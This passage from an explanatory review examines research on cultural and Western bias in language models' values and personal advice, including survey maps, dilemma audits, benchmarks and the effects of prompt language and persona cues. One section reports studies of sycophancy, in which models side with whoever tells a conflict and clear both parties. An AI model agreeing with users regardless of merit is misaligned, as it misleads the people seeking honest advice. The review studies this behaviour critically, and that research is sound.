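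Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made a similar case with five larger models and 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number, neither of which alters a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

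They also asked models to rate pairs of cover letters, one rewritten in an individualist tone and the other in a collectivist one. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach made a significant difference, although all three should presumably agree on what makes a good letter. Asking the model to give reasons first had no significant effect on this pair but large effects on some others, such as letters with a long-term or a short-term outlook.

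Omitting a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values with a four-point scale, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the noise directly. For each model and question, they took the spread of the answers across random seeds, added the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, and divided the sum by the spread between models:

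noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

The denominator of that fraction measures the spread between models, not the spread between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would shrink and the ratio would rise, even though the shared lean would be obvious. The ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank GPT-4o against Claude, but little reason to doubt that both give answers far from Jordan's.

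In the invented example, if the model moved 2.4 units straight towards Country B, it would end up 2.6 units from B and 1.7 from Country A, so A would still be nearer. But the same shift could easily reorder Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, whose distances from GPT-4o differed by no more than a quarter of a unit. With this much noise, the results can support the claim that GPT-4o is closer to northern Europe than to the Middle East, but not that it is closest to Finland.

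Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, took a more favourable view of models. With the help of GPT-4, they wrote about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and tested whether models' answers stayed similar across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They also asked 165 people some of the questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were about as consistent as the people or more so. For related questions on one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for people, on a measure that reaches about 0.46 when answers flip completely between yes and no.

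Model size explains part of the disagreement, because Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on GPT-3.5 and a model with only 7 billion parameters. It doesn't explain all of it, because Khan and colleagues used some of the largest models of their time. Khan and colleagues mostly changed the format of the answers, whereas Moore and colleagues changed the wording of the questions, and a model's answers may well stay consistent under one kind of change but not the other.

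Consistency also depended on the topic. Llama 3 was almost perfectly consistent about women's rights but nearly as inconsistent as possible about euthanasia, and people's consistency varied in a similar way. The cultural map relies on some equally contested topics, so it may be testing models on the topics where their answers are least consistent.

### What a questionnaire can show about an adviser

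None of the map's ten indicators concerns duties to parents. The closest is probably respect for authority, though the two are not very similar. Khan and colleagues found little support for inferences such as expecting a model with secular and tolerant answers to tell the eldest child to take the job abroad. They grouped countries by a few of Hofstede's six dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those from all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was hardly better than chance, both for the real national scores and for the models' versions of them.

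A survey prompt also asks the model to answer as "an average human being", whereas the eldest child is writing to an assistant. A model might describe the average person as having fairly Finnish values and still advise the child to talk to the whole family first. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but that nobody can assume the same of a model.

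For the topics it covers, a questionnaire can still establish the first of the four claims, that a model's default judgements are closer to those of some populations than others. The evidence for a Western lean is good on personal freedom and tolerance, because the lean appears across different developers, question wordings and generations of model. That is a reason to expect a similar lean in advice on closely related matters, such as whether a young man should tell his religious parents that he is gay, but a much weaker reason to expect one in advice about who should look after elderly parents.

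Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people actually use them and limiting claims to those situations. For advice, that means giving a model realistic dilemmas and reading what it writes. The drawback is that nobody has yet put a newly written dilemma to representative samples in dozens of countries.

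## Advice on personal dilemmas

A dilemma audit gives models realistic personal dilemmas and scores the values in their advice. The eldest child's question comes from one such audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, which the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata published in April 2026. Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with people's answers to existing surveys on related topics.

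The audit has ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a student hates a degree that their parents went into debt to pay for. In another, a husband expects his wife of six months to give up her career. Others involve an arranged match, a loveless marriage with young children, a manager's bad decision, a dismissive doctor, a family ashamed of therapy, a religious event that clashes with a career opportunity, and a relative who is harming people outside the family.

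Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in early 2026, answered dilemmas for users from ten countries. For nine of the countries, each model answered every dilemma three times: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, each model answered every dilemma once, in English with no country named. The models gave 840 answers in total.

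Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the advice score is the average of the two. Jeripity Venkata then took the country's average answer to a World Values Survey question, rescaled it to run from 1 to 5, and subtracted it:

survey gap = advice score − country's survey score

In the paper's example, the dilemma about a wife's career in India, the advice scores 3.9 and the survey score is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than the people of that country.

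The average gap over all 840 answers was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and +0.68 for Germany, but −0.43 for Japan. By model, it was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Among the dilemmas, the gap was largest for the wife's career (+1.85), the arranged match (+1.78) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44), and clearly negative only for the manager's bad decision (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models favour individualism in private life but deference at work, and that they treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

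These would be striking results if the survey scores measured what their labels suggest, but most of them do not.

### The wrong survey questions

The audit identifies its five survey questions by number, but in the World Values Survey's list of variables, four of those numbers belong to questions on other topics.

| Dilemmas | Label in the audit | What the survey question with that number covers |
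|---|---|---|
| Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged match, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child, relative doing harm | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Therapy, religious event | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |

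In principle this could be a harmless slip, with the right data under the wrong numbers. The published counts for the "divorce" question show that it is not. When interviewers asked whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), something they wouldn't mind (2) or a bad thing (3), the average answer was 1.100 in World Values Survey data for Nigeria, 1.564 in World Values Survey data for the United States and 2.794 in World Values Survey data for Japan. If Nigeria is set to 1 and Japan to 5, the American score is:

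1 + 4 × (1.564 − 1.100) / (2.794 − 1.100) = 2.10

This is exactly the audit's American score for "divorce". The calculation also shows that the scale runs from the lowest-scoring country to the highest, although the paper says it runs between the ends of the answer scale. If it ran as the paper says, Japan would score about 4.6, not 5.

The worked example also uses 2.08 as India's score on the gender question, but that is India's average over all five questions. The audit's appendix gives the gender score as 1.00, which would make the gap 3.9 − 1.00 = +2.90. With either figure, the example compares advice about a woman's career with how much Indians trust their universities.

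The finding about workplace authority relies on survey answers about confidence in government. In the World Values Survey data for Mexico, 54% of respondents had no confidence in the government at all, so Mexico gets the maximum "authority" score of 5.00. Because no advice can score higher than that, advice to a Mexican employee could never count as too individualist, however strongly it urged the employee to stand up to the manager.

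Japan's negative gap is open to the same objection. Its survey score is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap on those four cannot be positive whatever the model writes. Two of those scores are 5.00 because about 81% of Japanese respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, and the other two because few respondents considered religion important. Jeripity Venkata tested the Japanese result by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, and the gap widened to −0.48, but the calculation still included the two religion scores of 5.00.

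Germany's positive gap would be puzzling even if the measure were sound, because it would mean that the advice is more individualist than the views of a rich Western public. The audit's tables imply a gap of about +0.65 for the United States as well. "Western" would then be the wrong word for the advice, since Westerners' own views would be less individualist. The tables also imply gaps of about +1.2 for both Russia and China, which are larger than India's, although the paper reports that Nigeria and India have the largest.

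Choosing the right questions would have helped. The survey has one on divorce and another on obedience in children. It also has the item on children's duty to care for their parents, which the audit did not use. (The data files label this item as care for an ill parent, but interviewers using the World Values Survey master questionnaire ask about long-term care.)

Even then, the subtraction would combine two kinds of measurement. A survey score summarises many people's opinions on a general question, while an advice score is a judge's impression of one reply to one person. People who think divorce is nearly always justifiable might still tell a particular couple to wait until the children are older. A 4 on the survey may therefore not mean the same amount of individualism as a 4 for advice.

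### What the advice scores show on their own

The survey gaps are not a sound basis for comparing the advice with local opinion, but the advice scores do not depend on the survey. Across all models and dilemmas, they were:

| User's country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
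| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

The American prompts were in English and named no country, and the answers scored 4.23. Nigeria's first column used the same prompts, so together these 60 answers are the only ones in the audit that show the models' defaults in the strict sense. They average 4.2, well on the individualist side of the midpoint of 3.

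In eight of the nine rows, the score without a country name is between 3.90 and 4.17. Users writing in Russian, Korean or Portuguese therefore got advice about as individualist as users writing in English did. Hindi is the exception, at 3.15, close to an even balance between the individual and the family. By this measure, the models gave Indian users their most collectivist advice, though the paper presents that advice as one of the worst mismatches.

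Naming the country usually lowered the score, by about half a point for Mexico and 0.4 for Nigeria, but raised it slightly for Brazil. In English with the country named, advice to Japanese users scored the same as advice to Chinese and Mexican users. Naming Japan made the advice more collectivist, which may well reflect an old stereotype of the country, but naming several other countries had the same effect.

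Once the country was known, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's advice did not differ significantly. These shifts are small on a five-point scale, and neither would clearly remain significant after correcting for three tests. Jeripity Venkata also used Google Translate for the prompts, so some of the difference may come from how natural the translations sound. Other studies have varied the prompt language more thoroughly.

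The contrast between marriage and work also appears in the average advice scores, which can be found by adding the survey scores back to the gaps. The averages were about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged match and 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, but only 3.1 for the manager. So the models were much more willing to back the individual against a family than against a boss. It is unknown whether they deferred to bosses more than local people would.

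All of these results depend on the two AI judges, because no human readers scored the replies. The judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges may also share the lean they were supposed to detect. If so, they could rate a reply as balanced when an Indian reader would find it pushy.

The judges also knew each user's country, so they may have marked the same answer differently for a Nigerian and an American. The two sets of plain English answers offer a limited check, because their prompts were identical. The scores were 4.17 and 4.23, so the country label probably made little difference in that case.

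### Choosing between ten cultures' answers

An audit does not need a judge if the models choose between ready-made answers. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) contains 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other parts of life, each with ten possible answers. Each answer represents one of the ten cultural clusters in GLOBE, an earlier study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The clusters include Nordic Europe, Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. The answers do not mention their cluster, and Rahman and Salam balanced their order so that no culture benefited from coming first.

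A model choosing at random would pick each cluster's answer 10% of the time. On average, the 17 models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time, and every model chose it more often than any other. The share ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. On family dilemmas it averaged 23.9%, the highest of the seven subject areas. Germanic Europe came second with 12.4%, while Eastern Europe (5.6%) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) had the lowest shares.

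The word "Western" fits these results only loosely. Sub-Saharan African answers got 11.5%, slightly more than the 11.3% for the Anglo cluster (the English-speaking West). The Anglo answers should have done better if the models had simply absorbed American values from American text. Together, the Nordic, Germanic and Anglo answers got about 44%, compared with 30% expected by chance, and most of the excess is Nordic. Tao and colleagues' survey results also pointed towards northern Europe, although their method was quite different.

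The models' stated reasons do not seem especially individualist either. The models cited loyalty to one's family or group more often than any other value, in 38% of explanations overall and 55% of GPT-4.1's. They cited gender equality, which many people associate with the Nordic countries, in under 6%. Rahman and Salam describe the style the models favoured as egalitarian, consensus-seeking and focused on long-term goals. A model with this style might tell the eldest child to call a family meeting and draw up a care plan, which is hard to place on a scale from individualist to family-centred.

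OpenAI's o3 wrote all ten answers to every dilemma, so the Nordic advice that the other models preferred was o3's version of it. If o3 wrote the Nordic answers in the measured, constructive tone that assistants tend to use, the models may have preferred them more for their tone than for their cultural content. Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its cluster, but six people can hardly judge that reliably for 62 societies.

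The benchmark also has no human comparison. Readers in Lagos or Manila might prefer the "Nordic" answers too, particularly if those are the most diplomatic ones. The results therefore show that the models share a preference, but not how far it is from anybody else's. All the prompts were in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

The developer's country explained little of the difference between models. The models from the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, fell into different groups, and models were usually most similar to others from the same company.

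### Norm against preference

Borah and colleagues did collect human answers for PACT, their benchmark of narrower scenarios about local norms and personal preferences. In each scenario, the model has to choose between two actions. For example, a guest at a dinner in India can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot, and a diner in the United States can tip 15 to 20% or round up the bill. Most of the scenarios concern manners and everyday customs, so less is at stake than in an arranged marriage.

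The models disagreed a good deal. Meta's Llama allowed the personal preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral almost always followed the norm, Qwen and DeepSeek usually did, and OLMo was in between. Five of these six were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but some larger models showed broadly similar patterns. Mistral comes from a French company, so models from Western developers do not always make individualist choices.

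The models were more willing to allow preferences about taste, style or identity than those based on habit or convenience. They also gave foreigners more leeway than locals. This fits common sense, but it means that people who depart from their own country's customs get the least support.

Borah and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that trains a model to follow requests. Llama became considerably more likely to allow personal preferences and Qwen slightly more so, while DeepSeek and especially Mistral moved towards the norm. Post-training therefore doesn't always make models more individualist. The effect apparently depends on what a developer rewards. Training that stresses the user's freedom to choose could favour preferences, while stressing respect and appropriateness could favour norms.

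For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States through the online research platform Prolific. They collected 4,098 judgements on 63 scenarios. Participants said both what they would do themselves and what people would consider socially appropriate.

In Brazil and India, participants were more willing to follow a preference themselves than they thought was appropriate. In the United States and South Africa, the reverse was true. The differences were modest, but they do not fit the simple view that Americans put themselves first and Indians follow custom. An adviser who relies on a description of Indian norms may overestimate how closely an Indian user wants to follow them.

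People presumably know more exceptions to their own customs than to other people's, which may explain the low agreement among participants judging their own country. That disagreement makes it difficult to correct a model by teaching it a single local norm.

Llama, GPT and Qwen followed the norm more often than the human participants did, even though Llama and GPT were the models most willing to allow preferences. OLMo followed it far less often than the participants did. Some well-known models therefore seem too conformist about everyday customs for the people they would be advising. This may be partly because people who take online studies are probably younger and less traditional than their compatriots. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that models always push users towards personal freedom.

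The models were also poor at recognising which questions divide people. The researchers asked them to answer as participants of different countries, ages and genders, then compared how much the models' answers varied on each scenario with how much people's did. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT. A model can therefore choose the majority's answer without indicating that nearly half the people asked would disagree. The eldest child asking for advice may find it as useful to know that families like theirs are split as to know the most common view.

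### Siding with the person who asks

The high scores for advice about marriage and family have another possible explanation. In nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, the person asking is also the person whose freedom is at stake. The wife, not her husband, asks about her career, and she writes that she does not want to give it up. A model that simply sided with the user would support her, and a judge would record the advice as individualist. The same model might support the husband as much if he wrote first.

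To separate the two explanations, a researcher can let the other person ask. Suppose the eldest child's mother writes that her son wants to move abroad, that she is struggling and that she would like him to stay. A model with an individualist default should gently tell her to let him go. A model that sides with the user should help her to persuade him. If c is the advice score when the child asks and p is the score when the parent asks, both on the scale from 1 to 5, then:

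lean = (c + p) / 2 − 3

siding = (c − p) / 2

In an invented example, the advice to the child scores 4.2 and the advice to the mother scores 2.8. The lean is then 0.5 and the siding 0.7, so more than half of the apparent individualism in the advice to the child comes from the model taking the user's side. If the advice to the mother also scored 4.2, the lean would be 1.2 and the siding zero. An audit that tests only the child's account cannot distinguish these cases.

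Sycophancy researchers have built tests of this kind. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for flattery in personal advice, draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were wrong. Later versions add an account of the same conflict from the other person's side. In an example from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a teenager is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other account, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues. A model that tells each of them they did nothing wrong is probably agreeing with whoever asks, although both could have a point.

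Models can behave like this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a chatbot persona designed to be strongly sycophantic cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 such pairs, or 63%. An ordinary assistant, without that design, may do this much less. Separate experiments on flattering advice study its effects on users.

Who is telling the story can influence a model even without a flattering persona. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. The models adopted and developed the teller's interpretation in 13 of 36 answers when the story was in the first person, compared with 7 of 36 when it was about somebody else. For conflicts between teachers and students, the counts were 4 of 9 and 0 of 9. The samples are tiny and one author coded all the answers,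 but the difference is in the direction the rival explanation predicts.

Models also rarely decline to take a position because they have heard only one side. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) put 690 simulated personal conflicts to four models and asked who was wrong. None refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often commented on the situation without giving one.

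Some results suggest that siding with the user is not the full explanation. In the workplace dilemma, the employee is sure that the manager is wrong and knows a better plan, yet the models' advice was close to neutral. A model that agreed with every user would have encouraged the employee to speak up. The models' advice may protect the user's interests more than it echoes the user's opinions, since an employee who stays quiet keeps the job. But a wife who defies her husband and both families also takes a considerable risk, and the models gave her far bolder advice.

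Borah and colleagues also varied who wanted to break the norm. In some scenarios, the person deciding what to do wanted to break it and the other person wanted to keep it. In others, the roles were reversed. If models favoured the person making the decision, they should have allowed the norm to be broken more often in the first case. Llama and GPT instead allowed this more readily when the other person wanted it, which looks more like courtesy than taking sides. But both people were characters in the scenarios, so neither was a user hoping for support.

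Siding with the user also doesn't easily explain the preference for Nordic answers in CCD-Bench. A model that sided with the user would presumably choose Anglo answers about as often as Nordic ones, but Nordic answers were chosen nearly twice as often. Siding better explains the advice about marriage and family, where users say they are in conflict with relatives. The flipped Reddit conflicts show how to test this. The disputes between the wife and her husband, or the eldest child and the mother, could be flipped in the same way, in several languages, with readers from the countries concerned scoring the replies.

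## Changing the language or naming a country

A model with a Western default might still give good advice if the prompt indicates where the user lives. The eldest child could indicate this in several ways. Writing in Hindi is a hint that people give without thinking about it. Adding "I am from India" states it directly. Telling the model to answer as a native Hindi speaker goes further, because the model then has to play somebody else. All three point to the same country, but models respond to them quite differently.

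Language is only a rough guide to culture. People speak Spanish in some twenty countries, and many Indians and Nigerians write to their relatives in English. A model that adapted only to language would treat a user writing in English from Lagos like one writing in English from Ohio.

### The language of the question

For *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang gave the same psychological tests in English and in Chinese to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times in each language and reset the system between runs, according to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026).

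Some tests measured social orientation, meaning whether someone puts personal goals or the group first. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* gives "I respect decisions made by my group" as one of the statements the models rated. In another test, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with family, friends or colleagues. When the questions were in Chinese, both models gave more group-minded ratings and chose circles that overlapped more.

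The other tests measured thinking style. The models judged whether somebody's behaviour came from personality or from the situation. They assessed arguments that were valid but absurd, such as one concluding that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. They also estimated how likely things were to change, such as whether two fighting kindergarteners might become lovers as adults. In Chinese, the models gave more weight to the situation, rejected the cigarette argument more often and expected more change. Psychologists call this style holistic and associate it with East Asia.

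In the test closest to advice, the models had to help an insurance company choose a slogan. GPT favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family’s future, your promise" in Chinese. This may not show a change of values, because a company that asks for a slogan in Chinese presumably has Chinese customers, and a human consultant might have given the same two answers.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. The 100 runs show only that a model answers a particular item consistently, not that it would answer other items the same way. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new ones for each of four tests and gave them to eight newer models, four American and four Chinese.

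The language of the prompt made no significant overall difference across the eight models in any of the four tests, though some models' answers did change with the language in particular tests. GPT-4.1, for example, was sensitive to language in two of them. In a fifth test, which reused the overlapping circles, only ERNIE changed its choices.

The new tests differ from the originals in ways that could have hidden an effect. In the test that replaced the social-orientation scales, a sample question is about how likely two people in conflict are to improve their relationship, which has little to do with loyalty to a group. The instructions also told the models not to assume unstated details such as "cultural background". In the test about personality and situation, Sun and Wang apparently told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which would tend to remove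 any difference between the languages. Their results are a good reason not to generalise from GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, but they do not show that the original findings were wrong.

*Nature Human Behaviour* told Sun and Wang that their critique did not challenge the original conclusions as much as the journal looks for. Three months after the critique appeared, Zhang and Lu told Dolan in an interview that they expected similar patterns in other models but urged caution about assuming them.

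A much larger dataset helps explain the disagreement. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn gave ten models 63 survey items in 11 languages and checked whether the answers varied between languages as people's answers vary between the matching countries. For Hofstede's individualism score, the correlation averaged 0.36 but ranged from 0.79 for GPT-4o to −0.31 for Mistral. Across all six of Hofstede's scores, the average was only 0.10. Lu and colleagues may therefore have found an effect partly because they looked at social orientation, where language seems to matter most. With different models, they could easily have found no effect.

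### Naming the country

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also tested explicit cues. One version of the prompt was in the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Another was in English and named a culture, asking for the perspective of a Turkish person, for example. A third combined the local language with the named culture. They included a plain version too, but left it out of the main analysis because models kept switching between answering as people and answering as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as not at all important because an AI doesn't need it.

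Native speakers corrected the translations, and each model answered every question 12 times in each version. The researchers collected the resulting 332,640 answers between November 2024 and April 2025.

Naming the culture in English raised the average correlation for individualism from 0.36 to 0.78, and every model scored at least 0.58. Using the local language as well lowered the average to 0.59. Across all the questions, the combination did no better than naming the culture in English. One possible explanation, from earlier research, is that much of the models' information about other cultures comes from English text. If so, that information may reflect an outsider's view.

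Switching the language changed the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but the changes matched real differences between people less closely. If a user gets different advice in Hindi and English, the Hindi advice is not necessarily closer to what people in India would say.

Naming a culture did not remove the models' lean towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whose people answer these questions similarly. On some subjects the models' answers hardly changed with the language or the culture named. People's views on whether homosexuality is justifiable differ widely between countries, with a standard deviation equal to 59% of the average rating. For the models' answers, the figure was 10% when only the language changed and 29% when an English prompt named the culture.

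*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found the same shortfall in newer models. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper, for how appropriate they were in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings, and their estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the real averages did.

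The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey results at between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity, which would give the models more text to learn from.

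Using the language of the original survey helped a little here. For 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and widened the differences between societies, though those differences stayed too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because the survey used the same Arabic text in both. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English.

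When Eriksson and colleagues asked about everyday manners without naming a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default answers were less similar to Americans' actual ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

The wording of the cue also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, for 13 countries. They measured the gap between each answer and the distribution of people's answers, and how much of that gap each cue closed compared with a plain English prompt. The percentages below are calculated from their averages, and a negative number means the cue moved the answers further from people's.

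| Cue | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| "I am from…" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| "Answer as if you are from…" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| "How do you think someone from… would answer?" | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

The improvements are small, even allowing for the fact that no cue could close the gap completely, because one answer can't match the varied answers of a whole population. A person asking for advice would most naturally write "I am from India", but this had very little effect on GPT-5.4 and no useful effect on Qwen. The most effective cue asks for a prediction about other people, which is a different task from advising the user.

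The improvements were largest for countries that differ strongly from the English-speaking world, such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and on subjects such as religion. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States. Questions about trust in institutions were much harder. GPT-5.4, for example, failed to predict how much people in China say they trust their institutions.

A model can also move a long way without getting closer to the intended country. In the six-country comparison by Luther and Brown, GPT-5 was 87 points from the United States and 255 from Japan when the prompt named no country. Under a Japanese prompt, it was 318 points from the United States but still 253 from Japan, and it was closer to India, France, China and Iran than to Japan. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from Japan fell from 252 points to 98. But when the prompt named France, it moved further from France and ended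 up closest to the United States. A fault in Hofstede's disputed scores for Japan would not explain why the two models reacted so differently to the same instruction.

These results fit those of Tao and colleagues, who found that naming a country helped for most countries but made things worse for others. Better wording can help further. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that searches for the prompt whose answers come closest to a country's survey results. In most settings it did better than prompts written by hand, but hardly any user will use such software before asking for advice about a parent.

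### Advice from a "native speaker"

The evidence so far comes from ratings and survey questions. In Jeripity Venkata's audit of actual advice, naming the country usually made the advice somewhat more collectivist, while switching to the local language made little difference for most languages. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested advice on a larger scale, using 600 questions from an English-language forum about interpersonal problems, divided equally between work, friends, relationships and family. One asks how to get a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced.

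Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered several versions of each question. They answered the original in English. In the native-language version, they received a machine translation into one of 12 other languages and answered in that language. In the persona version, they received the English question with an instruction such as "You are a native Korean speaker" and answered in English.

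The models then had to choose a course of action for each problem. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority. Redirection meant taking a less direct route, such as mediation or compromise, and disengagement meant stepping back.

| Version | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
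| English, as a "native speaker" | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

The persona moved the models about a third as far from confrontation as the native language did. For Japanese, Korean and Chinese together, the confrontation rate fell to 23.0% in the native language and to 28.0% with the persona. For German, Dutch and Swedish, the rate was 34.1% in the native language, the same as in plain English, and rose to 37.0% with the persona.

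Most of the shift seems to come from the language in which the model reads the question, rather than from bad translation. When Won and Hu asked the question in the other language but required an answer in English, the models chose confrontation 30.1% of the time. When they translated the questions into the other languages and back into English, the rate was 35.4%, slightly higher than with the originals.

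The choice of model mattered more than either cue. In the native-language version, Google's smallest Gemma model chose confrontation 18.7% of the time and the largest 46.3%. Both chose it slightly less often with the persona. The persona usually produced a higher rate than the native language, and this gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.6, which chose confrontation 19.3% of the time in the native language and 30.4% with the persona.

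The written advice also differed. In one example, a user complains that her boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean reply suggests telling him that she hopes he won't hear her feedback as an attack. Its reply in the persona of a "native Korean speaker" suggests demanding that he take responsibility. The persona replies generally used more warm and friendly words but gave less practical help with what to say and when. AI judges rated the practical help, though a second judge largely agreed with the first.

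Won and Hu warn that none of this is evidence about real speakers. They did not ask any Koreans, and the problems came from an English-language forum, so the less confrontational Korean answers cannot be taken as authentic Korean advice. The experiment shows that assigning a persona is a poor substitute for changing the language, but not which answers a Korean reader would find more sensible.

### A friend who may be depressed

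The same differences can affect whether somebody seeks medical help. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, told ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to respond as a bilingual person who had grown up in either China or the United States. Each model was given a message, in English or Chinese, from a friend of the same background who described having no energy and finding it hard to concentrate. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. Each model produced 100 pairs of ratings for every combination of language and country.

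ChatGPT-4o's average rating for recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. DeepSeek's was 70.0 in English and 46.1 in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o's recommendation did not differ significantly by country, but DeepSeek was less likely to suggest a therapist when the friends were from China. The effects of language and country were additive for DeepSeek, and the reported averages imply a rating of about 73 for Americans writing in English and 36 for Chinese people writing in Chinese.

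A friend with depression does not need less help because the people around them attach a stigma to it, and a model that copies the stigma into its advice makes it harder for the friend to get past it. Some would call such advice culturally sensitive. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chinese–English bilinguals also had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read a scenario in English, and seeing a therapist may be harder for a person whose relatives disapprove.

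How depressed the friend is should depend even less on the language. DeepSeek's ratings averaged 62.9 in English, but in Chinese it gave exactly 40 in all 200 attempts, which looks more like a quirk of the model than a judgement about Chinese culture. The experiment used one very short message and asked for ratings rather than written advice, so it does not show that Chinese speakers receive worse help. A bilingual user could still reasonably ask about a worrying symptom in both languages.

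### When adaptation becomes stereotype

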